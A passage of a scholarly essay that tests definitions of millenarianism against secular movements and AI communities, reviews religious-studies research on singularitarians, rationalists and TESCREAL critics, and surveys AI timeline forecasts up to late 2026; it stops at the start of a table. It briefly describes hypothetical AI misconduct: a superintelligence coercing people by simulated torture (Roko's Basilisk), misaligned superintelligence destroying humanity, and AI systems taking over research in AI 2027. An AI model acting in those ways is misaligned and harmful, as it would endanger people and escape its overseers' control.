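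Wojcik also includes people who rely on human effort instead of divine guidance. Some draw on spiritual principles, some combine spirituality with science, and some leave religion out. His secular examples include *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), in which the journalist Jonathan Schell argued that a large nuclear war would end civilisation but that people could prevent it by disarming. He adds Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, Bill McKibben's *The End of Nature* and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, which also warn of disaster in the hope that people will act to prevent it.

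The spiritual and secular forms share a fear and a call to action, but they give people different kinds of power. Lueken's followers could save the world only by doing what heaven prescribed, and only if God agreed, while Schell's readers needed only their governments to agree. The spiritual groups' claims of success are also harder to check. The Aetherius Society, a UFO religion that George King founded in the 1950s, says it stores its members' prayers in "Spiritual Energy Batteries" and releases them when disaster threatens. Members credit these prayers with ending the Cold War and preventing an earthquake that would have sunk California. Wojcik observes that some groups adopt such explanations only after a prophecy has failed. Campaigners for a treaty may also claim too much when no war comes, but historians can examine what the treaty changed.

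### Landes on the perfect world and its nearness

Richard Landes, a medieval historian who ran the Center for Millennial Studies at Boston University from 1996 to 2003, published *Heaven on Earth* in the same year as Wessinger's handbook. In his preface to Searle and Newport's essay collection *Beyond the End* (2012), he uses "millennialism" for the dream of a future perfect world "in the flesh, in history". He uses "apocalyptic" both for the sense that the change to that world is near and for the scenario by which it will come. He objects that Wessinger makes nearness part of millennialism itself and uses "apocalyptic" as a synonym for catastrophic millennialism.

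Landes's definition is narrower than Wessinger's in requiring the perfect world to be on earth, as Cohn's did, so a hope for heaven alone is not enough. It is much wider in another respect, because a person can be a millennialist without expecting the perfect world soon. Landes's example is Immanuel Kant, who wrote that philosophy could have its own belief in a millennium, though not a wildly enthusiastic one. Landes thinks Enlightenment thinkers worked for a perfect society that only later generations would see. When the French revolutionaries decided the time had come, the same hope became apocalyptic. The Korean Confucians who caused Wessinger difficulty fit easily into this scheme as millennialists who are not apocalyptic.

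Landes sorts movements by their scenario and, separately, by the society they hope for:

- In a **cataclysmic** scenario, destruction clears the way for the new world. It is **active** if the believers do the destroying and **passive** if they leave it to God.
- In a **transformative** scenario, people change their hearts and the new world arrives peacefully.
- The perfect society is **imperial** if some people will rule over others in it, and **demotic** if it will be egalitarian and free of coercion.

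The dispensationalist scenario is passive and cataclysmic. Landes describes global jihad as active, cataclysmic and imperial. The prophets who imagined warriors beating swords into ploughshares had a transformative scenario and a demotic goal.

Landes's scheme handles violent believers in progress better than Wessinger's does. In the Oxford handbook, W. Michael Ashcraft calls Marx a "violent progressive", which sounds like a contradiction because the label mixes a goal with a method. Landes has more terms to learn, but each describes only one feature of a movement, so he can say that Marx wanted a demotic society and expected an active cataclysm to produce it.

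Landes's definition also doesn't require a superhuman agent. According to Crawford Gribben's essay in *Beyond the End*, *Heaven on Earth* covers the Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten, the Papuan cargo cults, the French and Russian Revolutions, Marxism, Nazism, UFO believers and jihadists. Landes considers the secular movements fully millenarian. Marx's opponents, some of them on the left, mocked him as a millenarian enthusiast, and he replied that his work was scientific. Landes suspects that secular millennialists often hide the origins of their ideas, even from themselves, so he asks whether scholars should take Marx at his word.

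Cohn's test does depend on believers' own account of themselves. Each method seems right for a different question. An outsider can compare a movement's hopes with those of the Taborites, and a denial from its members does not show that the two differ. But to determine what power a movement relies on, a scholar must establish what its members believe. Overruling their account requires evidence from elsewhere in their writings or behaviour.

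*The Paradox of Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, a chapter of *Apocalypse without God*, explains more exactly how a religious scheme becomes secular. It breaks the Christian version into four beliefs: society is corrupt, a crisis is coming, God directs the crisis, and a lasting utopia follows. The secular version changes only the third, replacing God with human or natural forces. Its utopia has to be more modest, because without miracles people will still die, but believers expect it to be free of strife, poverty and violence.

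The chapter also suggests why people with no religion find the scheme attractive. The more perfect an ideal society is, the less possible it looks, but a more modest one may not seem worth the sacrifice of working for it. Expecting a great crisis seems to solve this problem, because the crisis would remove whatever made the ideal impossible. The chapter distinguishes this belief from what the theologian Jürgen Moltmann calls "exterminism", the expectation that war, economic collapse or environmental ruin will destroy life on a huge scale and that nothing better will follow.

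### Five secular cases

Whether Marxism counts as millenarian depends on the definition. A revolutionary Marxist expects the working class to overthrow capitalism and create a classless society on earth. If she expects this soon, and expects it to end the evils of human life rather than just reduce them, her belief has all of Cohn's features except "miraculous". Talmon's five adjectives also fit it, though the word "religious" does not. It meets Landes's definition and the secular version of the four beliefs.

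Wessinger's definition gives no clear answer. Marxists have often written as if history followed laws that no individual could stop. Such a law might just count as one of the "superhuman agencies" of the encyclopedia article, but it cannot have the "will and plan" of the later wording. Wessinger still counts Mao's China and the Khmer Rouge as millennial movements, without saying what the superhuman agent was in either case. Landes points out that the Oxford handbook has no chapter on Marx or communism as millennial phenomena. Dropping the superhuman agent would be the easiest way to reconcile her definition with her examples, but it would remove the main difference between her definition and those of scholars who fully include secular movements.

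**Nazism** fits the wider definition more easily. It promised salvation to one people, on earth and soon, in a Reich that was supposed to last a thousand years. Hitler also liked to invoke Providence, which partly fits Wessinger's criterion of a superhuman agent, though the Nazis relied on the army and the police to carry out their plans. Cohn's requirement that believers expect supernatural help is harder to satisfy. Wessinger and her contributors have described Nazism as progressive, revolutionary, avertive and nativist, the last being her term for movements that want to free a people from oppressors and restore an idealised past. These labels can all be accurate because they describe strands of belief, and a large movement may contain several.

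Earth First!, an American movement founded in 1980, became known for sabotaging logging equipment. Wojcik does not name it, but he writes that some radical environmentalists see the destruction of society as a necessary and inevitable part of an unalterable design to renew the world. He lists them beside Heaven's Gate and the Millerites, the American Adventists who expected Christ's return in the 1840s. An Earth First! member who thought this way would not be avertive. Whether she was a millenarian would depend on who she expected to benefit. She would meet Landes's definition if she expected a remnant of humanity to live in harmony with the wilderness. If she expected the forests and wolves to recover without people, she would not meet Wessinger's, which requires the "well-being" of the faithful, because nobody in the movement would be saved. Members who only wanted to stop a particular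 dam or logging road do not meet any of the definitions.

**Nuclear disarmament** is the clearest case. The campaign fails Cohn's, Talmon's, Wessinger's and Landes's definitions because Schell's readers, like those of the secular writers Barkun discussed, could hope for a smaller risk of disaster but not for salvation. It counts only as secular avertive apocalypticism, and only for people who thought war was near.

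In the same decade, Elizabeth Clare Prophet's Church Universal and Triumphant tried to prevent nuclear war by reciting "decrees" that called on the ascended masters for protection. *New Religious Movements* presents this as a leading case of avertive apocalypticism. The church and the campaigners feared the same weapons, which governments had aimed at cities. They differed over what would stop a war, so what a group fears does not determine its type.

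**Climate activism** resembles the disarmament campaign, but climate harm builds up over decades, so "imminent" fits some warnings much better than others. Activists also want different things. Most demand lower emissions, which would leave them with a less damaged version of the present world. Anyone who expects the climate crisis itself to bring down a corrupt economy and open the way to a just and lasting society holds all four beliefs of the secular apocalyptic scheme. Both kinds of activist may join the same marches, so it would be a mistake to classify the whole movement by the views of either.

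The wider definitions include secular movements such as Marxism and Nazism because these promise a new order to a chosen class or people. Most disarmament and climate campaigners fall outside them because they promise only to prevent something terrible.

### Is the category too wide?

Landes acknowledges that a scholar who looks for a belief in the coming transformation of an evil world into a just one will find it in Nazism, Marxism, Islamism and even literary theory. He concedes that such a scholar may end up seeing millennialism everywhere, which could leave the word meaningless. He replies by asking whether the West might really be that millennial. He argues that failed hopes for a perfect society helped produce modern democracy and technology. If he is right, scholars who use a narrow definition would miss one of the causes of the modern world.

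Wessinger also has a more practical reason for studying such a range of movements, because mistakes about them can kill people. In 1993 federal agents besieged the Branch Davidians, a small Adventist group near Waco, Texas, and seventy-six members died on the last day. She argues that the agents' pressure strengthened the members' faith in their leader, David Koresh, and in his prophecies. This is a good reason for officials to learn about millennialism, but it gives little support to a wide definition. The Branch Davidians expected Koresh to come back from the dead and set up God's kingdom in the Holy Land, so Cohn's definition already covers them. The Solar Temple and Heaven's Gate support her case better, because Cohn's definition would have excluded them.

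In the opening essay of Searle and Newport's collection, Gribben, a historian of evangelical religion, objects that the word properly belongs to interpretations of Revelation 20, and that scholars who apply it to anything with a similar structure lose sight of what each tradition believes. He also argues that Wessinger's two types are the old Christian ones renamed. English writers coined "premillennial" and "postmillennial" only in the mid-nineteenth century, and the terms do not fit even earlier Christians. Ashcraft himself found that the New England Puritans held "some of both". Gribben also noticed the problem with imminence, more than a decade before Wessinger discussed the Korean Confucians. He writes of Landes that by "reducing the complexity of the pattern, he can find it everywhere".

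The objection about Revelation is the weakest of these, because the word spread beyond Christianity long ago and would be hard to confine again. The complaint about Landes is stronger. In his own preface, he finds millennial premises in postmodern theory and says that the philosopher Judith Butler's hopes for a shared state of Israelis and Palestinians deserve "a thoroughly millennial analysis". If the word covers hopes like Butler's, it means little more than a strong hope for a better world.

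The charge applies more to Wessinger's use of her definition than to the definition itself. Her wording excludes anyone who expects no superhuman help, and therefore most political movements. Yet she applies it to communists without identifying such help. She also hears an optimistic millennial theme in Barack Obama's slogan "Yes we can!", though she does not claim that his campaign was a millennial movement. The wide definition can distinguish between groups only if readers apply every clause, including the ones Wessinger sometimes passes over. The table shows what each definition requires when read this way.

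| Definition | Collective salvation | Place | Timing | Extent of the change | What brings it about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohn | Required | Earth | Soon and suddenly | Perfection | Supernatural agencies, with or without human help |
| Talmon | Required | Earth | Soon | Total and final | Left out of her five terms, though she assumed divine action |
| Wessinger | Required | Earth or heaven | Soon, though she accepts a gradual case | An end to the unpleasant limits of human life | A divine or superhuman agent, alone or with human help |
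| Landes, millennialism | Required | Earth | At any time; "apocalyptic" if believers think it near | A perfect society | Any power, including people alone |
| Wojcik, avertive apocalypticism | Not required | Disaster threatens the earth | Disaster is near | None required beyond survival | People prevent the disaster, under superhuman guidance or by their own efforts |
| Wojcik, avertive millennialism | Required | Not specified | Disaster is near | Salvation as well as survival | The actions that prevent the disaster also help to bring salvation |
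| *The Paradox of Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, secular form | Required, as a utopia | Earth | A crisis is coming | A lasting ideal society in which people still die | Human or natural forces, working through the crisis |

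## What have scholars of religion found when they studied AI communities?

Scholars of religion have written about hopes and fears about intelligent machines since at least the 1990s, and most find close parallels with Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. They rely mainly on books by a few prominent futurists, and their definitions are usually looser than Cohn's or Talmon's.

### Technology as a means of salvation

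One of the earliest studies is John Bozeman's 1997 chapter on technological millenarianism in the United States. According to Crockford's entry in CDAMM's dictionary, *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (2021), Bozeman wrote about "quasi-religious groups" who believed technology had the power to save. He discussed eugenics (the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children), cryonics (the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and the prospect of an intelligence explosion.

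Bozeman called eugenics a millennial movement because it aimed to create the Kingdom of God through superior breeding. Crockford's example is the Oneida Community, a nineteenth-century religious colony whose founder, John Humphrey Noyes, matched couples by their physical and spiritual qualities. Participants saw themselves as "martyrs to science". The term "millennial" fits Oneida better than the American lawmakers who introduced forced sterilisation from 1907 onwards, unless they too expected a perfect society. Cryonics is also a mixed case. Its supporters often expect to wake in a golden age of health and prosperity for everyone, which would be a collective salvation, but a contract to freeze one body offers salvation only to that person.

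Bozeman's chapter came out three years before Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles*, so its findings can apply to the singularitarians' forerunners but hardly to any community today.

Crockford's own entry, first published in 2017, comes closer to the subject of AI. She uses "millenarianism" in a "looser sense", to mean the prediction of a sudden change that will either perfect humanity or destroy it. A prediction of destruction alone would not meet Cohn's or Talmon's criteria, but under Crockford's definition, someone who expects AI to kill everyone, with no salvation to follow, is a technological millenarian. She compares the optimistic outlook with postmillennialism and calls the pessimistic one apocalyptic. A critic who cites her entry to prove that the AI safety community is millenarian has therefore proved it only in the looser sense.

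### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

The best-known studies are by Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books about robotics and AI. Geraci's (2010) book of the same main title argues that such ideas now affect life across much of Western culture.

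*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) sets out the parallel step by step, drawing mainly on two books by the roboticist Hans Moravec, *Mind Children* and *Robot*, and two by Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*. Ancient believers felt alienated because they thought evil ruled the world, while Moravec and Kurzweil feel held back by bodies that learn slowly, forget quickly and die. Instead of the kingdom of God promised in the ancient texts, the two futurists promise a cyberspace where people will live for ever after "uploading" their minds, that is, copying them into machines. They expect these minds to have robot bodies at first and later only virtual ones.

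Moravec and Kurzweil even expect a resurrection. They hold that a person is a pattern of activity in the brain, so a computer that simulated a dead person accurately enough would bring that person back. They expect intelligence to then spread through space until the universe becomes a single thinking machine. Evolution takes God's role in this scheme, since both men think it makes this outcome inevitable.

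Geraci acknowledges exceptions. The engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains instead of leaving their bodies, and the AI author David Levy does not say precisely whether or how people will upload their minds.

Geraci's three elements only partly overlap with Cohn's five features. Both require a radically new world, but Geraci also requires new bodies and leaves out Cohn's "collective" feature. Geraci took his elements from ancient writings, whereas Cohn took his features from groups of people. An author with no followers could therefore meet Geraci's definition.

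Geraci nevertheless concludes that transhumanism, the belief that reason and technology can overcome the limits of human life and ability, is a religious movement. He uses a definition from the historian of religions David Chidester, who describes religion as the way people work out what being human means in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanist groups usually call themselves philosophical or scientific, but this definition applies whatever a group calls itself. It is also very wide. A campaign for animal rights asks where humans stand in relation to other creatures too, and few people would call it a religion for that reason. Geraci and Robinson (2019) apply the same approach to individuals, arguing that entrepreneurs, scientists and engineers who advocate a future of uploaded, immortal minds "have engaged in religious work".

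Geraci also looked for signs that people outside this circle of authors shared their ideas. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. In a survey he advertised on robotics websites, 30 per cent of enthusiasts had read at least one of the books. He regards this as wide popularity, although 70 per cent had read none. He also cites a 2008 special report on the singularity in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, but most of its contributors thought the event was far off or impossible. His evidence establishes that many engineers had heard of these ideas, but not that many believed them.

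### A world that is inadequate but not evil

Crockford points out that ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers thought the present order morally evil, while the futurists Geraci studied consider it only ignorant and inadequate.

Geraci describes both outlooks as dualistic, but the ancient dualism mainly sets good against evil, while the modern one sets mind against body. This difference weakens the comparison, because if the problem with the world is that bodies fail, there are no wicked people to defeat and no need for a judge to separate saints from sinners. Moravec and Kurzweil therefore offer nothing like Talmon's division between God's people and the ungodly.

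This point may not apply to the AI safety community. Its members blame particular companies for endangering everyone, much as Barkun's secular writers blamed small, powerful groups.

Geraci later argued, in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, an extract from a more recent book, that most Hollywood films people call apocalyptic are really "eschatological", because they show the end of the old world without the start of a new one. Apocalyptic believers, in his view, are fundamentally optimistic. This usage is narrower than Barkun's, who called secular predictions of doom apocalyptic. By Geraci's standard, MIRI's warning of human extinction is not apocalyptic. A member of this community would qualify only if they also expected a transformed world after the danger.

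### Did the futurists borrow from Christianity?

Geraci says that Apocalyptic AI both resembles Jewish and Christian apocalypticism and "directly borrows" its view of the world from it. His best evidence is a comparison with Japan, where he thinks different religious traditions produced different hopes. When Japanese factories first installed robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them, though he said no one could be sure they would ever become conscious. People there could accept robots as part of ordinary life and didn't need them to provide an escape from it.

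The contrast makes it plausible that religion influences what people want from machines. But Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and Geraci accepts that the research needs much more data. Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, argues instead that transhumanism expresses ancient wishes that many cultures share. If he is right, Kurzweil could have formed his hopes without the influence of the Book of Revelation.

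In *The Singularity and the Rapture* (2012), the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compared Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* with books by three contemporary American evangelicals, Hal Lindsey, Rick Warren and Rob Bell, whose combined sales he put at perhaps more than 100 million copies. According to Lindsey, the Rapture is the moment when Christ will take all true believers up from the earth and give them bodies that do not age or decay.

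Lindsey resembles Kurzweil most, since both expect the cosmos to be transformed in stages, beginning within about a generation. Lindsey expects the Rapture, then seven years of tribulation, a thousand years of peace and a last rebellion, after which Christ will take apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassemble them into a new heaven and earth. Kurzweil divides cosmic history into six epochs, with the singularity at the end of the fifth. In the sixth, he expects intelligence to gradually fill the universe and possibly pass into other universes.

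The other two evangelicals have less in common with Kurzweil. Warren thinks it futile to speculate about when Christ will return, and says Satan's oldest temptation is the idea that people can become gods. Bell expects God to renew this world with human beings as partners, which makes him closer to Kurzweil on the role of humans but further from him on timing. Cole-Turner concludes that the Christian and technological visions share many features but are profoundly different.

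He does not decide whether one produced the other. He suggests that centuries of Christianity may have created a culture of "perpetual discontent and expectation", or that the technologists may be inventing a religion of their own. His method could not settle the question, because he compares finished books without tracing who read what. He also chose only Kurzweil to represent the singularity, and describes him as standing "somewhat on the margins of transhumanism". Transhumanists differ widely over how likely a singularity is, according to their own FAQ, which he quotes.

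### Fieldwork among transhumanists and rationalists

The anthropologist Beth Singler observed two groups. In 2016 she attended a two-day transhumanist conference that a philosophical society held at a British university, and joined in its discussions. About sixty people came, most of them young white men studying philosophy or science. One speaker told them they had an urgent duty to phase out suffering in all sentient beings. Others imagined descendants who would no longer be recognisably human and would leave the earth. Singler called this "existential hope" and thought it followed the pattern Geraci had described, of a perfect new world and glorified bodies. When she suggested in a group for newcomers that the society's search for an ultimate moral rule sounded like talk about God, people strongly denied it.

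Her other case was LessWrong, which she read without posting. In the forum's 2016 survey, 84 per cent of those who answered the question on religion held no religious views. She concentrated on a thought experiment from 2010 known as Roko's Basilisk, after the member who proposed it. Roko imagined a superintelligence that aims to do as much good as possible, and could do more the sooner it existed. To push people into building it, it might torture anyone who had known of the idea and failed to help, perhaps by simulating them after their death. Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had psychologically damaged some readers. Members compared the thought experiment with Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the stakes are infinite, and with the hell they had heard about in Sunday school.

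Singler treated the Basilisk as a case of "existential despair". It suggests that atheists can develop a fear very like the fear of hell, but it is poor evidence about the AI safety community, because it began with one person's post and nobody knows how many readers took it seriously. The Basilisk also gives people a reason to build superintelligence faster, whereas MIRI wants development to stop.

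Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, ranks the Basilisk above an actual church as the most influential attempt to organise belief around an all-powerful AI in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. He does not show that anyone ever joined a community devoted to the Basilisk.

The former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski founded the church, Way of the Future, and told the American tax authorities that it would worship a godhead based on AI. He closed it in 2021 and announced its revival in 2023, claiming a "couple thousand people". Epstein also interviewed Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who regards the resurrection of the dead and the singularity as the same thing. Epstein offers Cannon as his answer to the objection that many people who talk about godlike AI may be half joking. But Cannon fitted the singularity into a religion he already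 had, so his case does not show that secular singularitarians have created one.

### The TESCREAL thesis and its critics

In an influential essay of 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped together seven ideologies that they believe lie behind the race to build AGI. Their name for the group, "TESCREAL", is an acronym:

- **Transhumanism**
- **Extropianism**, an early and very optimistic branch of transhumanism
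- **Singularitarianism**
- **Cosmism**, the hope that intelligence will spread through the universe and remake it
- **Rationalism**, in the sense of the LessWrong community
- **Effective altruism**
- **Longtermism**, the view that improving the far future is one of the most important things people can do now

The list covers most of the AI safety community as well as the singularitarians. Accelerationism has no letter in the acronym, but Torres groups it with the movements that do.

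In the Social Science Research Council essay *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), the religion scholar Suzanne van Geuns writes that Gebru and Torres trace institutional and biographical links from the eugenics movement to present-day AI subcultures. By her account, they warn that the promised utopia could repeat the horrors of the twentieth century. They also reject alignment as a safeguard, because they consider aligning AI with the values of Silicon Valley's engineers the greatest danger.

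Torres makes the claim about end-time belief separately, describing a "secular religion" that gave atheists the meaning they had lost with traditional faith, and a worldview "just like Christianity". Torres knows both sides of the comparison firsthand, having grown up among evangelicals who expected the apocalypse and spent years as a transhumanist.

Shared institutions and biographies can support the claim that today's AI communities descend from eugenics. That descent would make them millenarian only if eugenics was itself millenarian, as Bozeman thought, and the communities inherited that part of it. To show that the communities now expect a collective salvation, Gebru and Torres would have to examine what members say about the future.

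Van Geuns doubts that the historical connection, which she does not deny, can serve as an accusation. She argues that eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century, and that its influence is so widespread that a link to it does not single anyone out. She also objects to Torres's use of "secular religion" to expose a fraud. In her experience, scholars of religion learn that being determined to rescue people who have been duped usually hides more than it reveals. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", openly hoped in 1904 that it would become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future", so he would not have felt exposed by the phrase. Seth Lazar objects more to Torres's evidence than to the vocabulary, complaining that Torres leaves out many strands in the history of AI.

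Van Geuns uses the phrase for a story in which authority passes from one age to the next. She finds this story in the manifestos of Andreessen, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Altman, for example, thanks past generations for building the "scaffolding" of progress, as if their society had existed to prepare for AI. She writes that all three are sure people have everything to gain and nothing to lose. That description fits Andreessen better than Amodei, whom she calls the least exuberant.

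Another critic, the computing lecturer Syed Mustafa Ali, connects AI apocalypticism with race, not only with eugenics. He places both Apocalyptic AI and talk of existential risk in a long history of colonial domination, and calls the result "algorithmic racism". His argument is about whose interests these ideas serve, so it could be correct whether or not the people who hold them form a millenarian movement.

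### A six-stage story about AI "doomers"

Few of these scholars consider the AI safety community on its own. Ruby Thelot comes closest in *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay about "doomers", people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Thelot defines millennialism broadly, as belief in a coming transformation that will change everything, and divides the typical millenarian story into six stages: a corrupt present, a prophecy, tribulation, a threat to human survival, a divine or supernatural rescue, and utopia.

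Thelot then finds all six in writing about AI. In these accounts, human bodies are imperfect and technology will free people from them, but mass unemployment will come first and misaligned superintelligence may destroy everyone. The researcher who solves alignment is the rescuer, and an age of abundance follows.

This story combines the beliefs of opposing camps. Optimists such as Kurzweil promise freedom from the body, while writers such as Yudkowsky warn of extinction. Some people hold both views, but Thelot quotes no one who believes the whole sequence. Thelot also defines the rescue stage too broadly. It can include scientists who divert an asteroid at the last moment, so a real programme to track asteroids would match much of the pattern. Thelot infers from these similarities that the warnings matter less for policy, but a warning that follows an old pattern can still be correct.

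### Whose beliefs do the studies describe?

| Scholar | Main material | Test applied | Community the work can speak for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bozeman | Eugenics, cryonics and early ideas of an intelligence explosion | Belief that technology can save | Forerunners of the singularitarians |
| Geraci | Popular books, chiefly by Moravec and Kurzweil | Elements of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypticism | Singularitarian authors |
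| Cole-Turner | Books by Kurzweil and three evangelicals | No fixed definition; compares the kind, causes and stages of change | Singularitarians who follow Kurzweil |
| Singler | A conference and an online forum | Geraci's account of apocalypse | Transhumanists close to the singularitarians, and one episode among rationalists |
| Crockford | Earlier scholarship and futurists' predictions | Sudden perfection or destruction | Singularitarians; AI safety only in the looser sense |
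| Gebru and Torres | Institutional and biographical links | Descent from eugenics | Leading figures in AI safety and singularitarian circles |
| Van Geuns | Manifestos by an investor and two company heads | A handover from one age to the next | Andreessen's wing of accelerationism, and AI executives |
| Thelot | Texts about superintelligence | Six stages of a story | AI safety writers, mixed with optimists |

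The evidence is strongest for the singularitarians, but even that evidence is more about authors than followers. A reader may buy *The Singularity Is Near* for its charts of computer speed and ignore the chapters on the destiny of the universe. Geraci's survey counted readers, and the LessWrong survey that Singler used recorded religious affiliation. Neither figure shows how many people expect a perfect world, how soon they expect it, or whom they think it will include.

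The research is also dated. The work described here by Bozeman, Geraci, Cole-Turner, Singler and Crockford all dates from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Crockford repeats the AI researcher François Chollet's argument that an algorithm can solve only the specific problem it addresses, such as playing Go. Large language models have since made that argument hard to defend. The communities have changed too. When Geraci was writing, MIRI was still the Singularity Institute, and a scholar could reasonably have studied its members together with Kurzweil's admirers. Doing so today would group people who want superintelligence with people who want to ban it.

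Accelerationists are the least studied of the three groups. Most of the studies are older than e/acc, and van Geuns's reading of Andreessen's manifesto reveals little about the pseudonymous engineers who started e/acc. Someone who posts "e/acc" in a social media profile may believe in a cosmic drive towards intelligence, simply dislike regulation, or enjoy annoying effective altruists.

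## Do AI communities expect the change to come soon and suddenly?

Norman Cohn's criterion of imminence requires salvation to come both soon and suddenly, while Yonina Talmon's requires only that it be close at hand. An engineer who expects superintelligence within three years, after a steady climb that everyone can watch, would not meet Cohn's criterion because the change would not be sudden. Neither would one who expects it to arrive over a weekend, but fifty years from now.

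### The singularitarians' dates

The oldest date in this tradition has already passed. In a 1965 paper, I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge (1993) quoted that sentence in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved steadily for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Crockford reports this as a prediction that it would come no later than 2030, which overstates Vinge's certainty.

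Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed. If so, the computers of the day might be as much as ten billion times too weak to match a brain. Vinge wrote that in that case no machine would ever "wake up", and hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work.

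Ray Kurzweil's dates are later and more exact. In *The Singularity Is Near* he expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to follow in 2045. According to an archived encyclopedia article, *Technological singularity*, he reasoned that computing power had grown exponentially through several changes of hardware, from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected this growth to continue until computers exceeded the combined power of all human brains.

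Vinge called the creation of superhuman minds "imminent" when he estimated it was twelve to thirty-seven years away. That is a loose use of the word, although the wait is roughly the generation within which the evangelical Hal Lindsey expected the Rapture to begin, and far shorter than the centuries that readers of 4 Ezra had to wait. A group can also look more millenarian over time without changing its beliefs. Kurzweil's followers look more millenarian in 2026 than they did in 2005 because the date he set, 2029, is now three years away instead of twenty-four.

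### *AI 2027* and its authors' revisions

The AI safety community's best-known dated forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2027* describes AI progress period by period, from 2025 until AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. The scenario has two endings, one in which the companies race on and one in which they slow down.

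When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later, as they explained in a note added in November 2025. The two differ because the range of possible dates has a long tail. If the event can't happen much before 2027 but progress might stall for decades, 2027 can be the most likely year even though the chance of the event by then is well under half. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and that his co-authors' medians were later still. It suggests reading the story as a fast case, at about the eightieth percentile.

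The group's later forecasts use three milestones, and much of the confusion about its dates comes from mixing them up:

- An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would sooner keep than its human software engineers, if it had to give up one or the other.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for research. The company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without it.
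- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The authors have moved their dates both ways since 2025. In July 2025 Eli Lifland, a co-author, moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because the team had corrected its model. By the start of 2026 his median for an automated coder was early 2032. AI agents then improved at programming faster than the team had expected. In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland brought that date forward to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028.

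The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that a top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029.

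Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had sent a team into Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that is right, AI is already speeding up the development of better AI, which is the first step in the loop Good described.

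The evidence is weaker than the size of the revision suggests. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of what the team found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the estimate, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), OpenAI then published richer data about its own work and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. AI Futures said that its update was rushed and might contain modelling errors, but that these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

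### How typical are the leaders' dates?

Mother Jones cites Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board and a veteran of alignment research, who sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The magazine describes such short horizons as outliers and reports a consensus within the community that the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. This is one reporter's reading of a small group, not a poll, but it agrees with other evidence. The rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz shares most of the AI Futures writers' fears, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline.

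MIRI's main argument is that companies will build smarter-than-human AI before anyone solves alignment. That could be as true in 2060 as in 2027, so a member could accept all of MIRI's reasoning and still not expect such AI for decades.

Forecasts from outside the community have tended to be later, and they depend heavily on how the question is worded. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the survey asked about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2116, although the two questions describe almost the same achievement. Those answers are now three years old, and AI has since come to do much of the programming at the companies that build it.

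| Forecaster | Event | Expected date |
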